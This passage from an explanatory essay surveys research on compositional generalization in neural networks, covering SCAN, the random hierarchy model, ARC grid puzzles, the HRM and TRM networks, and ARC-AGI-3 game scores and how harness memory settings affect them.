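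The method is still more than scaling, because adding ordinary SCAN data would not have changed the meanings of the words. Somebody had to notice that fixed meanings let the network memorize, and then design data that prevented it. The design is new but modest, since it changes how engineers train the network and not the network itself.

A language model might get similar practice without anyone planning it, since ordinary text often introduces a new term and then uses it. GPT-4 evidently didn't get enough, because it scored only 58% on the 2023 task. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so its score is little evidence about current models.

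### More tasks and larger networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) asked in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* whether scaling alone could produce this kind of generalization. They used networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, without attention or other features meant to help with composition.

Their tasks combined interchangeable modules. Each module was a set of weights, and adding several together produced a small network that turned input numbers into output numbers. The learner received the input numbers and a description of the modules in use, and had to produce the network's outputs. The number of possible tasks grows very fast. With 32 modules, there are 906,192 ways to choose six.

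They found that training on more tasks and using a larger learner both improved its performance on combinations it had never seen. The number of training tasks the learner needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. In one setting, with 16 modules combined three at a time, the learner's outputs accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct ones, whether the description named the modules or only gave examples of the task.

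Larger networks did better, which is a little surprising because they also have more room to memorize. Redhardt and colleagues partly explain this by proving that a network can perform all the combinations with a number of units proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorizing every combination would take exponentially more. The general solution therefore becomes far simpler than memorization as the number of modules grows, but they do not prove that gradient descent will find it.

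The result depends on every module appearing in training, and on every group of modules sometimes appearing together with modules outside it. If the second condition fails, different sets of modules would produce exactly the same training data, so no learner could tell which set was right. Accuracy also fell when some modules appeared only rarely.

The "jump" test seems to break the second condition, because "jump" never appears with any other word in training. "Turn left" comes much closer to meeting it, since its action occurs throughout the other commands. So the scaling result and the SCAN failure are compatible. Scaling works when the data connect the parts, but a learner that sees a part only in isolation needs an assumption about how it combines with others. People already have that assumption, and the transformer acquired it by practicing on changing grammars.

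Experiments in computer vision also support the emphasis on variety. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that the diversity of the data drives compositional generalization, while the amount of data alone does not. *COGITAO* (2025) tested the claim about network size with visual grid tasks. Going from 1 million to 25 million parameters made no noticeable difference, but the number of training examples stayed at 100,000, so the experiment did not test scaling the network and the data together.

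Variety may not always be enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which good coverage of the combinations was insufficient. Redhardt and colleagues used only synthetic data, and they acknowledge many studies in which larger models still did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones. Nobody knows all the modules in real text, so it is hard to check whether the conditions hold there.

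### Writing out the steps

A similar problem appears when a language model has to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate steps, for example to name the birthplace of a song's composer. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one 2026 study, models could combine facts about a person or thing only if it had already appeared in such combinations during training. Other studies found that transformers do better if they apply the same layers repeatedly, which is a new design.

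Writing out the steps seems to help models a great deal. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with operations on sequences, such as reversing them or removing duplicates. In training, one operation appeared only by itself, much like "jump", while the others also appeared in multi-step problems. Models that wrote out their intermediate results still used the isolated operation accurately in nine-step problems, while models that gave only the final answer did poorly.

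A likely reason is that writing out the steps turns a nested problem into a series of single operations on a sequence, each of which the model has already practiced. But the models also needed some practice with series, since those that had seen only single steps got worse as the problems grew longer.

### Why depth makes a hierarchy learnable

None of these experiments explains why a network can learn nested parts from a manageable number of examples. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues studied this question in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023; journal version 2024), using artificial data, which they call the random hierarchy model, that is simple enough for a calculation.

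The data come from a tree of rules, and the network has to name the class at the top from the symbols at the bottom. Suppose there are eight classes, three levels of rules and eight symbols to choose from at each level. Every class has eight rules, each of which replaces it with a different pair of symbols. Every symbol at the next two levels also has eight rules of this kind. The rules are random but stay fixed once chosen. To produce one example, the computer picks a class and applies rules at random:

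1. The class becomes a pair, such as d g.
2. Each symbol becomes a pair, giving p r r t.
3. Each symbol becomes a pair again, giving 1 5 3 3 2 7 6 1.

The two r's became different pairs, 3 3 and 2 7. These pairs are synonyms because either can stand for r without changing the class. In a picture, they would be like two ways of drawing an eye.

Producing an example takes one choice at the first level, two at the second and four at the third. With eight options for each of the seven choices, there are 8^7 inputs per class, or 8^8 = 16,777,216 in total. Yet a deep network needs only about

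P = n_c × m^L

training examples, where n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of rules per symbol and L is the number of levels. Here that is 8 × 8^3 = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs.

The network needs so few examples because it doesn't have to learn each input separately. Once it treats synonymous pairs of symbols as the same, it can replace each pair with one symbol, which shortens the input from eight symbols to four, then to two, and finally to the class. It can find the synonyms from their frequencies, because pairs with the same meaning occur equally often in each class. It does need enough examples to estimate those frequencies.

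Within one class, three choices determine the first pair of symbols in the input, so there are 8^3 = 512 ways to produce a first pair. These are spread over 64 possible pairs, an average of eight ways per pair. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies from pair to pair by about 1/√8, or 35%, and this variation is the signal that distinguishes pairs with different meanings.

The noise comes from the limited number of examples. There are 8 × 64 = 512 combinations of a class and a first pair, so P examples contain each combination about P/512 times, with a random error of about 1/√(P/512). The noise falls to the size of the signal when P/512 = 8, which gives P = 4,096. In general, with v symbols at each level, setting P/(n_c × m × v) equal to m^L/(m × v) gives P = n_c × m^L, because the m × v cancels.

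This is a simplified argument for large numbers of rules, but it agreed closely with experiments on deep networks. The advantage grows rapidly with the number of levels:

| Levels | Symbols in the input | Possible inputs | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 32,768 |

Networks with only two layers did much worse, needing a number of examples that grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. But depth alone was not enough. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every pair equally common in every class, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs. The data were still hierarchical, but their small parts no longer carried any information about the class.

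Cagnetta and colleagues show that an algorithm that explicitly groups pairs with similar frequencies needs somewhat fewer examples to find the synonyms, about √n_c × m^L, or roughly 1,450 in this case. It is an open question whether ordinary training of a deep network can do as well.

The model leaves out much of what makes real hierarchies difficult. A pair of symbols never has two meanings, the rules contain no errors, and all the rules are equally common. Every tree has the same shape, while real sentences vary in length and depth. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that learning to classify a standard set of small photographs into ten classes would take 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need, but they assumed plausible values for m and L rather than measuring them.

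The test inputs also follow the same rules and frequencies as the training inputs, as in SCAN's random split. The formula therefore estimates how much data a network needs to learn a hierarchy from scratch. It doesn't cover a learner that has already learned a hierarchy and then sees one new word, as in the "jump" test.

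## Grid puzzles and small networks built for hierarchy

In the random hierarchy model, a network gets thousands of examples of one fixed set of rules, whereas the solver of a puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, gets two or three examples of a rule that applies only to that puzzle. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first collection of ARC puzzles in 2019.

### A puzzle worked through

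Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, an input and its output, followed by a test input. The solver has to work out how the inputs became the outputs, then produce the missing output exactly. People see the colors, but language models usually receive a digit for each color. Here is a small invented puzzle that uses the rule of a real one, with 0 as the background:

| Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
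|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 2 2 | 0 0 0 | 3 3 3 | 0 0 0 | 9 9 9 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 7 7 7 | 7 7 7 | 8 8 8 | 8 8 8 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 4 4 4 | 0 0 0 | 5 5 5 | 0 0 0 | 6 6 6 |

1. Touching cells of the same color form an object, so every input contains three bars.
2. One bar survives in each example. The survivors have different colors, but both lie between the other two bars.
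3. The rule is "remove the top and bottom objects", so the answer is a grid containing only the bar of 1s.

Unlike in Gentner's theory, the solver has to find the objects and relations first. Real puzzles are harder, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and the solver gets two attempts.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition behind the ARC test, which is that a generally intelligent system acquires new skills efficiently and solves problems that neither its design nor its training prepared it for. Skill at a familiar task is weak evidence of general intelligence because it can come from practice. Chollet therefore wanted a test that nobody could practice for. Every puzzle follows a different logic, and none requires language or any knowledge beyond what children usually have by the age of four, such as a basic understanding of objects and simple counting.

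How well people do on the puzzles depends on who takes the test. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) gave randomly chosen public puzzles to 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. With three attempts at each puzzle, they averaged 76.2% on the easier set and 64.2% on the harder one, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker.

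A harder collection, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and the original became known as ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that 407 people tested candidate puzzles for $115–150 a session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Two to ten people tried each puzzle, and the organizers kept only those that at least two of them solved. Between them, the participants therefore solved every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, but this doesn't show what one person would score.

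### From program search to reasoning models

Early entrants wrote a list of basic grid operations, such as rotating a grid or deleting an object, and had a computer try combinations until one reproduced every example. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so 100 operations can form 10 billion five-step programs.

In June 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the competition, announced a record of 39%. By the end of that year's competition, the best score was about 54%. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry with that score as a language model with test-time training. A model's weights normally stay fixed after its developers finish training it. In test-time training, the program trains the model a little more on each new puzzle's examples before answering. Two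 or three examples are very few for this, so engineers add rotated, flipped and recolored copies.

Reasoning models then raised the score sharply. ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 soon after the 2024 competition, and it beat the best entry by more than 20 points even on its low-effort setting. ARC-AGI-2 brought scores down again, and in 2025 they began to climb:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle | Puzzles used |
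|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best competition entry, 2024 | 54% | – | – | Private |
| o3 preview, low effort | 76% | – | – | Semi-private |
| o3 preview, high effort | 88% | – | – | Semi-private |
| Best competition entry, 2025 | – | 24% | $0.20 | Private |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% | $0.81 | Semi-private |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement program | – | 54% | $31 | Semi-private |

ARC Prize ran or verified all these tests. The private puzzles have never passed through AI companies' servers, whereas the semi-private ones have and could have leaked. The competition also limits spending to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The competition entries are therefore not directly comparable with the commercial models.

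The refinement program in the last row, from a company called Poetiq, is a refinement loop, which repeatedly uses feedback to improve a candidate solution. ARC puzzles suit this method because a program can test any proposed rule on the examples. In some loops, a language model writes rules as short programs, checks them and revises the promising ones. This revives program search, with the language model as a much better guide. Poetiq's loop added 23 points and cost 38 times as much. Poetiq also reports similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle.

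The most capable models now exceed 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues correctly judged that closing the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly a matter of engineering. They thought closing the gap in efficiency still required "fundamental science and new ideas", in particular a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. They believed that models, unlike people, reason well only in areas their training data covered.

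The cost per puzzle doesn't measure this kind of efficiency. Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.81 a puzzle, less than the $5 bonus that human testers received, but it had been trained on far more text than any person could read.

Test-time training, reasoning models and refinement programs are all new designs. Scaling also helped, since o3 did better when it used more computation on each puzzle. But none of these methods replaced gradient-trained networks.

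### A slow module and a fast one

These puzzles were also a direct test of whether a network needs built-in hierarchy. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published a small network in which one part was supposed to plan and another to work out the details, a hierarchy of goals and subgoals. The paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), takes the idea from the brain, where higher regions work on longer timescales than lower ones.

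The network, HRM for short, has 27 million parameters. Its slow and fast modules are both transformers with four layers, and each keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates as it works. To solve a puzzle, HRM goes through these steps:

1. An input layer converts the grid into a set of numbers, x.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, using x and the current slow state: z_fast ← f_fast(z_fast, z_slow, x). The slow state doesn't change during these updates.
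3. The slow module updates its state once: z_slow ← f_slow(z_slow, z_fast).
4. Steps 2 and 3 happen again, and an output layer converts the slow state into a grid.
5. The whole process repeats from the current states, up to 16 times, so the network can correct its earlier answer.

Step 5 is the outer loop. After every pass in training, the program compares the grid with the right answer and adjusts the weights. A small extra component learns when to stop making passes.

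Each pass applies a four-layer module six times, so 16 passes are equivalent to a network 384 layers deep. Wang's team considers this depth essential because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it produces an output.

HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0% on those of ARC-AGI-2, without training on text. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at its high setting. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size scored 21.0%, so HRM's architecture appeared to nearly double the score.

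### ARC Prize's audit

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested the network on semi-private puzzles, then changed its components one at a time. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.48 per puzzle and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.68. ARC Prize found the ARC-AGI-1 score impressive for such a small model but didn't count the ARC-AGI-2 score as meaningful progress.

The hierarchy contributed very little to HRM's score. When the auditors replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same, the score came within about five points of HRM's. They hadn't tuned the transformer, and HRM uses more computation for the same number of parameters, so those five points may not come from the hierarchy. With a single pass, the two designs did equally well.

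The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using more passes during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass to answer.

This probably explains the 21.0% in the original comparison. Wang and colleagues apparently ran their ordinary transformer without the outer loop, so it lacked both the loop and the hierarchy, and they attributed much of the loop's benefit to the hierarchy.

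The audit also limits what we can conclude from HRM's score about learning new rules. When HRM answers, it receives one input grid and an identification code for the puzzle, but not the puzzle's examples, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that code. Its training data therefore included the examples from the test puzzles, though not the test answers. This is allowed, because solvers are supposed to use the examples, but HRM can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

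ARC Prize then trained HRM only on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, and the score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's ability thus came from training on examples from the puzzles it had to solve, which is a form of test-time training.

Wang's team also had evidence from inside the network. After training on Sudoku, activity in the slow module varied in about three times as many independent ways as activity in the fast one. An untrained copy showed no such difference, but a similar one exists between higher and lower regions of the mouse cortex. The team acknowledges that this is only a correlation. The modules may well have taken on different roles, but the audit suggests that these add little to the score.

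### Smaller networks without the hierarchy

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) removed the hierarchy and got better results. The paper describes the slow state as simply the current answer and the fast state as working memory, so its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network. The network updates the working memory six times and then the answer once. It runs this cycle three times per pass, for up to 16 passes.

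The single network solved 87.4% of difficult Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82.4% for a version with separate networks for the two jobs. Dividing the working memory into several parts lowered the score to 77.6%, and using four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions, lowered it to 79.5%. The largest gain came from calculating gradients for more module updates during training. HRM calculates them only for the last two updates in a pass, to save memory, while TRM calculates them for all seven updates in the last cycle. Without this change, TRM would have solved 56.5%.

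These comparisons come from Sudoku, and at least one result doesn't carry over to ARC. Removing attention improved TRM's Sudoku score by almost 13 points but cut its ARC-AGI-1 score from 44.6% to 29.6%.

The next improvement on ARC-AGI-1 came from treating the puzzles as pictures. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) used a standard vision transformer, which reads an image in small square patches. Their network has no slow and fast modules and no outer loop. They place each grid at a random position and size on a larger canvas, so the network learns that a shape stays the same when it moves or grows.

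Hu's team trained the network on 400 puzzles, with about 1,000 extra examples of each, and then used test-time training on every new puzzle, which took about 70 seconds per puzzle on one GPU. They also trained on rotated and recolored copies of the puzzle, treating each as a separate task. This makes sense because a quarter turn changes "remove the top and bottom objects" into "remove the left and right objects". They chose the final answer by a vote among the network's outputs for 510 different views of the puzzle.

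All the scores below are from the public evaluation puzzles:

| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vision transformer | 18 million | 54.5% | – |
| Several vision models combined | – | 60.4% | – |

Hu and colleagues describe the network's 60.4% as matching the average person. The Mechanical Turk workers averaged slightly more, 64.2%, but had three attempts to the network's two.

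A vision transformer alone is not enough to solve these puzzles. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024) trained a plain one on a million examples of each puzzle, and for many puzzles it solved almost none of the test cases. Hu's version differs in several ways, including an explicit two-dimensional representation of position and the canvas. These changes build in some knowledge of space, which Lake and colleagues would recommend and Sutton would not. But the knowledge is very general, and most of it comes from altering the training data rather than from a specialized architecture.

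Other researchers have also concluded that the two modules are not essential. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) attributes HRM's gains mainly to repetition, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raises HRM's Sudoku score from 54.5% to 96.9% with methods that don't depend on the division into two modules. But both papers base this conclusion on earlier experiments, so neither independently confirms it.

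The small size of these networks is also a little misleading. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing the same weights saves parameters but not much computation. TRM has two layers, but 16 passes amount to 672 layers of calculation, and for ARC it repeats all this on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle before taking a vote. It also needed about three days of training on four high-end GPUs. That is still tiny by the standards of language models, and TRM outscored several of them, including DeepSeek-R1, which scored 15.8%. Unlike those models, TRM can only do the puzzles it trained on.

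### Secret puzzles, familiar format

ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles secret so that nobody can memorize the answers. Chollet and colleagues think this no longer prevents overfitting. If the secret puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model with enough training on the public ones can get a high score that overstates how well it solves unfamiliar problems.

Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which labeled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC uses for those digits. The prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colors, so the model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC data. Chollet and colleagues don't know whether Google included the data deliberately or how much it raised the score. They responded by changing the format to unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

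Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public puzzles with symbols such as ! and ?, which leaves each puzzle's logic the same. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

They interpret the drop as overfitting to the usual digits. That is plausible, but the models in the letter-string experiments also did worse with keyboard symbols, so symbols may just be harder for language models. The team calls its experiment preliminary, and it used only one set of symbols. GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a format it had probably never been trained on, so familiarity with the digits can't explain most of its score.

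### Correct answers from unintended rules

Beger's team, which includes Melanie Mitchell, also tested whether models find the rule a puzzle's designer intended. They used the 480 puzzles of *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), an easier collection in which each puzzle tests one of 16 basic concepts, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". Three reasoning models from 2025 had to give the rule in words along with the finished grid. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that fitted the examples, or wrong.

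The worked example above uses the rule of one of these puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4 and one of the human participants gave the intended rule for the real puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their color, and remove the first two. In the worked example, where all the bars are the same size, this rule would remove the two lowest numbers. That fits both examples, but in the test it leaves the bar of 9s instead of the bar of 1s. A person looking at the colors would be unlikely to consider such a rule, because colors have no numerical order.

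With the puzzles given as digits and reasoning effort set to medium, o3 solved 77.1%, slightly more than the human average of 73%. But when the models could also run code, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. People also mentioned objects and shapes more often in their rules, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values.

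The human figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the figure would be about 26%, almost as high as o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, so people probably relied on the intended concepts more often than o3, though how much more often is unclear. Classifying the rules also takes judgment, and pairs of researchers agreed on about 85% of the rules they both checked.

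The models were much less accurate when they received the puzzles as pictures instead of digits. Even when it could use code to analyze the pictures, o3 solved only 29.2% of the puzzles. But it gave the intended rule for 40.0%, so it often understood the rule but couldn't produce the right grid. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in word analogies, where a model could represent a relation and still fail to apply it. A model's score can therefore understate its grasp of a concept as well as overstate it.

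One objection is that people saw pictures while the models saw digits, and people given digits might have used numerical shortcuts too. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but reply that they are disputing others' use of high scores on these same digits as evidence of humanlike abstraction. They also don't regard the unintended rules as mistakes, since such a rule can fit every example. The difference matters in practice when the intended and unintended rules give different answers for a new case, as they do for the test input in the worked example.

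## Learning unfamiliar games without instructions

In an ARC grid puzzle, the solver receives worked examples and knows that the answer is another grid. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a collection of small video games that come without examples, stated rules or a stated goal. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has up to five keys and an undo key. In some games, the player can also click on a cell.

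*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the games, names four abilities that they require. In the game cd82, for example, a player needs them as follows:

1. Exploration. The player tries the keys and sees that one rotates a container and another dips it in paint.
2. Modeling. The player works out that the container's direction determines where the paint ends up.
3. Goal-setting. The player guesses that the aim is to copy the picture in the top left corner.
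4. Planning. The player chooses a series of turns and dips that will reproduce the picture.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Hierarchy here means dividing a goal into subgoals. Unlike Frostbite, these games award no points along the way, so the only sign of success is reaching the next level.

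Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test commercial models and reserves the remaining 55, which are fully private, for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so studying the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

### Scoring a model against people

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as how far it gets. For each level that it completes,

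level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that both rules changed in April because one lucky early choice could set the baseline for a level, and a player who was slower on one level could not make up for it on others. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level, and the cap is 115%.

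Later levels count for more. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a model completes the first three levels of a six-level game:

| Level | Human baseline | Model | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | – | Not completed | 0% | 15 |

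Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/21, or about 11%, although it finished half the levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so a score of 30% doesn't mean a model solved 30% of the games. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has taken five times the human number of actions on a level. In an official test, the 100-action run would end at 50 actions and score nothing.

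ARC Prize paid members of the public to come to a testing center in San Francisco and play the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it, so its claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that every player could solve every game. Players completed every level in 145 (42%) of the 342 attempts that ARC Prize lists for the public games. Everyone who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

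A score of 100% is therefore far better than an average person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible given how many attempts failed.

### From below 1% to 62.7%

ARC Prize's Standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games, provides very little help. Its prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win. The model has no tools, and whatever it writes in its visible reply carries over to the next turn. These are the main scores on the semi-private games with that harness:

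| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure is ARC Prize's recalculation under the April rules. Under the original rules, the best model at launch was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.37%. The rule change can't explain the later rise, because ARC Prize estimates its effect at about half a percentage point.

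Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was only time to test Opus 5 at high effort. At that setting, Astra scored 54.8%, still well ahead of Opus 5.

### Why the earlier models failed

Every run leaves a replay, so ARC Prize can examine how a model lost. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 160 runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 doesn't normally reveal its reasoning, so they ran it in a special mode that made it describe its thinking. It may have reasoned somewhat differently in the official test.

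Most often, a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two facts to copy the target picture, and it scored 0%. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game completed it.

The models also drew bad analogies. They mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and many others, then wasted moves testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about key combinations, as the ball-and-bricks game Breakout. In Gentner's terms, the models matched how things looked and then assumed that the relations would carry over.

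Even winning a level could mislead them. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was simple enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept the theory, clicked on each target to "fill" it, and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too early and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without committing to it. In the game ar25, where movements are mirrored, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirroring but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus 4.7 recognized the mirroring almost at once and completed the first level. On the second, it discovered a new feature, a mirror axis that the player can move, but then went wrong by following rules it had made up.

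### What the newer models did better

Opus 4.8 improved slightly on Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 interpreted a game as objects and systems, while Opus 4.7 had treated it as pictures, but that Opus 4.8 still committed to a wrong subgoal after succeeding on early levels.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. The model completed five public games that no model had beaten, four of them at least as efficiently as people.

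Astra's notes were even more compact. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a shorthand in which Astra recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans. In the game s5i5, one note divides a plan into three steps: extend the part with color 8 to length 3, retract the part with color 10 to length 2, then shorten the first part to length 1. The note was short enough for Astra to carry from turn to turn.

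Good notes matter a great deal with the Standard harness, because a model retains only what it writes down. But the replays don't prove that the notation caused the improvement, since a model that understands a game better will also write better notes.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness in which a model can write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes. It then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. This is impressive, but the test measures the model and its tools together, and the human testers had no such tools.

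### What a harness lets a model remember

In July 2026, OpenAI found that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 pictures fit. The baseline for level 6 of the game vc33 is about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model reached the end.

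OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from turn to turn, and instead of deleting old messages, it used compaction, in which the system summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI got that 38.3% on the 25 public games, while the 30.2% that Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier came from the harder semi-private ones, so the coverage that compared the two scores was wrong to do so. The valid comparison is between Sol's own two scores on the public games. OpenAI ran this experiment on its own model, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect.

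For Astra, ARC Prize ran the semi-private games both ways. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
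| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

Astra most likely earned its near-perfect scores because it could build on its earlier conclusions instead of reconstructing them every turn. OpenAI had already found that Sol thought for less time before each move and followed more coherent strategies once it could see its past reasoning. OpenAI also trains its models with their past reasoning available, so the Standard harness tests them under conditions they weren't trained for.

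In the lower rows of the table, Astra did better under the Standard harness with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). A plausible explanation is that a model that can't think privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If the "none" setting really turns private reasoning off, retained reasoning can't explain the jump from 35.2% to 96.7%, so the handling of past moves must matter a great deal too. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

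The 99.9% run was efficient in actions but cost far more than a human tester. It cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a tester cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

### Which kinds of help are fair?

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports how ARC Prize co-founder Chollet responded to OpenAI's July result. He accepts general settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer can use, but not harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He concedes that different settings for different companies may make comparisons uneven, which he can accept if the settings and costs are public.

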